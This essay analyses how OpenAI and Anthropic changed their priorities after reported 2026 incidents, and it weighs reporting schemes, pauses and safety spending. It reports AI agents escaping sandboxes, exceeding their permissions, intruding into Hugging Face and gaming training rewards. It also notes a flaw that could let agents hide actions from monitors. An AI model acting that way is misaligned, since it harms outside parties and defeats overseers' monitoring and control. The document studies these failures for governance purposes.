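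The biggest difference with frontier AI is probably who can see a failure. A safety inspector can see a missing guardrail, and anyone with a testing kit can sample tap water. Publicity can't do much about failures that show up only in an AI company's logs, and random visits would achieve little unless inspectors could search those logs. Bank supervision is the more useful model, because supervisors regularly receive internal data and can ask about anything odd.

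The lack of outside witnesses also makes employees more important. Aviation schemes accept reports from individuals and protect the people who make them, whereas the AI schemes mostly expect the company to report. Under a scheme like aviation's, the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' misbehaviour before the Hugging Face intrusion could have sent a short confidential note to a neutral body without going through their managers. Australia's planned protection for companies that report promptly would not necessarily cover such employees.

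A neutral body would have to be careful about what it published. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still describe the event usefully because there are many pilots and flights. With only five or six developers, readers could often guess which company a report was about, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped might help other people's agents escape too. Developers could receive the technical lesson privately, as Kolt and colleagues propose, but the public would then be less able to check whether anyone had acted on it.

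Publicity may also put less pressure on AI companies than it did on the employers Johnson studied. Workers at those employers were in danger and had unions to bargain for them. AI researchers have plenty of bargaining power because rival companies compete to hire them, but an escaped agent usually harms outsiders, such as Hugging Face or a government agency. Staff may still press for changes on other people's behalf, but they have less personal reason to.

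Governments could produce better evidence. There are too few developers to split into two groups and compare, but each one runs many tests and projects. A regulator could pick some of a company's projects at random for close outside review, then compare how often agents in the reviewed and unreviewed projects later exceeded their permissions. Teams in the same company talk to each other, so the unreviewed projects would probably improve a little too, as the uninspected sites did in the OSHA study, and the comparison would then understate the benefit of review.

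## Whether the companies changed their priorities

Nobody has run such a trial inside an AI company, so the evidence must come from what OpenAI and Anthropic did around the failures of 2026. Both slowed some of their work and moved staff or computing power to safety. But officials are not known to have requested most of these changes, and both companies kept releasing powerful models.

### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled release

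OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 28 July OpenAI had also deactivated the internal prototype involved. It then stopped reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

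OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August without saying when it began. If the pause was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, the day the state attorneys general wrote to the company. Members of a House subcommittee had written on 31 July to ask for a briefing. The pause may therefore have started just before or just after that first formal request, but neither letter is known to have asked for a pause.

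OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI delayed Astra on 7 August, and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So the government apparently heard about a decision OpenAI had already made. The government may still have influenced that decision, since OpenAI had seen what happened to Fable 5 in June.

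The delay was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical, judged its new safeguards good enough for release, and released it on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delaying it for a fixed period. By her standard the August delay was only a partial success, because on 20 September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

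OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, and work resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed what they found. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

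On 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, OpenAI also halted GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But OpenAI continued the product line, and by 1 December UK AISI had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### OpenAI's spending on safety

OpenAI's review of its old logs is the easiest change to price. Information Age reports that, according to OpenAI, the review costs more than $500,000 a day and occupies about 7,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. That is about $3 per GPU per hour, close to a normal rental price, so the figure is plausible but probably leaves out staff. A month of the review would cost at least $15 million, the top of the $4–15 million range that experts gave Fortune (2026) for the computing cost of investigating the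 Hugging Face hack. If OpenAI's figures are right, the review does move resources to safety, because chips reserved for reading logs can't train a new model.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity. Outsiders could check this number more easily than the others, because each organisation knows whether it received a notice.

Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". This would be the best available measure of the company's priorities if he had also given the starting share. Without it, the increase could be large, such as from 2% to 12%, or small, such as from 9% to 11%. The figure's meaning also depends on what OpenAI counts as alignment, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to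 sell.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, so it adds much less than 20% to the company's total computing cost. If the monitored work made up a quarter of that total, the monitoring would add about 5% to it.

All of these figures are self-reported except the experts' estimate in Fortune. OpenAI's statement on 30 November that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" is also self-reported, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes it without an amount.

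### Anthropic moved its engineers first

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The change was temporary and largely over before Anthropic knew about the breaches, as most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described these staff moves directly after Anthropic's pauses, so a reader could easily take both as a response to the July incidents.

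Anthropic says it acted because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It had also found faults in its training. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning (RL) on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze its RL environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. Officials were in touch with Anthropic about Mythos that spring, but there is no sign that they asked for any of these steps.

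These accounts come only from Anthropic, which published them on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had already been careful. It admits that the security work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the July breaches happened.

Anthropic did pause some work after the incidents. It says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own breaches. Anthropic then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. By the end of August, the evaluations and most of the RL had resumed, with a new monitor that blocks an agent's escape attempts before they run.

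A government finding probably contributed to one change at Anthropic, which now asks outside testers to check that a task is solvable and to state exactly what a model may touch. These rules closely match the faults that UK AISI admitted in its July tests. But they also fit Anthropic's three breaches, so the company might have written them anyway.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In the same month he pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. In October, Anthropic agreed to have METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Governments could learn a lot from the evaluations if METR is free to publish its findings or brief officials.

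### What the companies had promised

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Six months later it paused some training anyway. The written policy was therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's actions, although this time the company was more cautious than its policy required.

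Companies' frontier safety policies were vague across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard can't be the only reason for the low scores.

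Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

OpenAI's promise after the July intrusion to notify affected parties "where appropriate" is no firmer. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on external reporting, but it falls under the heading of critical safety incidents, which California already requires OpenAI to report.

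The scores measure only what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. A co-author of the study also led the work on the benchmark. The scores predate the 2026 revisions. Anthropic received its 34% before it dropped the pledge to pause, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy in August.

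### A delay and a share sale

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, but some reports described the postponement as a delayed release. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

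The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in a sale that raised a record $81 billion. It also came a few weeks after Democrats won the midterm elections, which made AI legislation more likely. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October. That was before the election, so the result can't have caused the decision, though it may help explain the essay's timing.

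Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But the company probably did reschedule something, as the same post concedes, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In this case, outsiders got a more reliable account of a safety decision through securities law than through any AI reporting rule.

The share sale could have influenced Anthropic in either direction. Investors want new products, and Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. But investors may also prefer a company that looks careful and is less likely to have its models taken offline. The shares rose on the day of the announcement, but an index was adding them that day, which obliged some funds to buy.

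Meanwhile Anthropic kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the listing. UNN reports that the company has since suspended general release of new frontier models. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, while Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days.

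Neither company intends to leave the frontier. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on the same day that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but they proposed conditions for going further rather than a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible and thinks many years of slowdown are needed, which makes the delays so far tiny by comparison.

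### Which changes came before officials asked

| Change | When | Known official request beforehand | Evidence beyond the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves engineers and freezes RL environments | From April | None | None |
| OpenAI pauses risky research runs and deactivates the prototype | Late July | None | None |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations | After it found its July breaches | None | Outside testers would have noticed |
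| OpenAI pauses RL for two weeks | Probably began by 4 August | Possibly a House request for a briefing | None |
| OpenAI delays Astra | 7 August | Questions about July, but none known about Astra | A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use | 20 September to 1 October | Questions from Congress and the EU | None |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The same questions | The missing release |
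| Anthropic delays pretraining | By 26 October | EU questions in August | The share prospectus |

The first three changes came before any known request about the incidents. The later ones came after officials began asking questions, but those officials mostly wanted information. None is publicly known to have asked for a pause in training, though someone may have done so in private.

When officials asked for something specific, companies responded differently. OpenAI gave Canadian police a contact point and limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 until it received an order.

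### The cases compared

| Case | How officials learned | Notification lag | Legal power | What the company did | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI's tests | None: officials knew first | None | Fixed the flaws in one business day | It wanted to protect customers |
| UK AISI's cyber tests | Its own monitoring | None: officials knew first | None | OpenAI promised a review; Anthropic set rules for testers | The companies' own July incidents |
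| Grok's images | Public posts and the press | None to measure: the images were public | Investigations and blocking | Restricted image tools in stages | Worldwide publicity |
| Tumbler Ridge | The press | About 8 months after the ban | No reporting duty; threat of a new law | Loosened its criteria for police referrals | OpenAI says it had already started |
| Fable 5 | Amazon's chief executive | Unclear; officials heard two days after launch | Export controls | Took the model offline; added a classifier | For the classifier, the wish to resume sales |
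| Hugging Face, US | Hugging Face's report, then OpenAI | About a day from 20 July; over three weeks from 27 June | No federal reporting duty; FTC demands | Paused training; expanded monitoring | The damage itself and publicity |
| Hugging Face, EU | OpenAI's briefing | A day or less from 20 July | Fines and formal demands from 2 August | Answered the August questions | It might have answered anyway |
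| Hugging Face, California | Public announcements | No report required | A reporting duty that did not apply | Asked for a stronger law | National scrutiny |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's email | 34 days to ASD | No reporting duty | Reported a later breach within 48 hours | Tighter monitoring since July |

Fable 5 is the only case in which a government action clearly forced a company to stop offering a model worldwide. In most of the other cases, another explanation accounts for what the company did at least as well as government contact does.

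The best evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed is the difference between its responses to two failures. In early July, its staff repaired the package store that agents had taken over and resumed the cyber tests. In September, it stopped its most important work on the day that a model got limited internet access, several days before the public heard about it. If OpenAI's dates are right, it had become much more willing to stop work after a failure that only it knew about.

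OpenAI's own alarm can't fully explain the difference. In July it described an internal model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped, so some of its staff already understood the problem. Between the two events, agents had attacked another company, the attack had been reported worldwide, and legislators, attorneys general and the European Commission had started asking questions. Harm to an outsider and the resulting publicity seem to have mattered most, since the first pauses began within days of the discovery and before anyone is known to have demanded them.

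Publicity also explains why Anthropic looked for its own breaches. Lawsuits explain the training pauses less well, because most of the suits against OpenAI concerned what ChatGPT had said to a user. They better explain OpenAI's caution about violent users, although the company loosened its referral criteria before the families sued.

Staff pressure best explains the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the researchers' objections are on record. It probably mattered elsewhere too. Several senior people responsible for safety or ethics had left OpenAI by mid-August, and many Anthropic employees had signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI. Officials seldom hear directly from such people, but staff can sometimes stop a release that no government had the information to question.

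Government contact could still have mattered more than the dates suggest. After June, every American developer knew that the administration could shut a model down within hours, so each had reason to act before anyone asked. But that effect would come from the government's legal power, and it would have influenced even a company that had told the government nothing.
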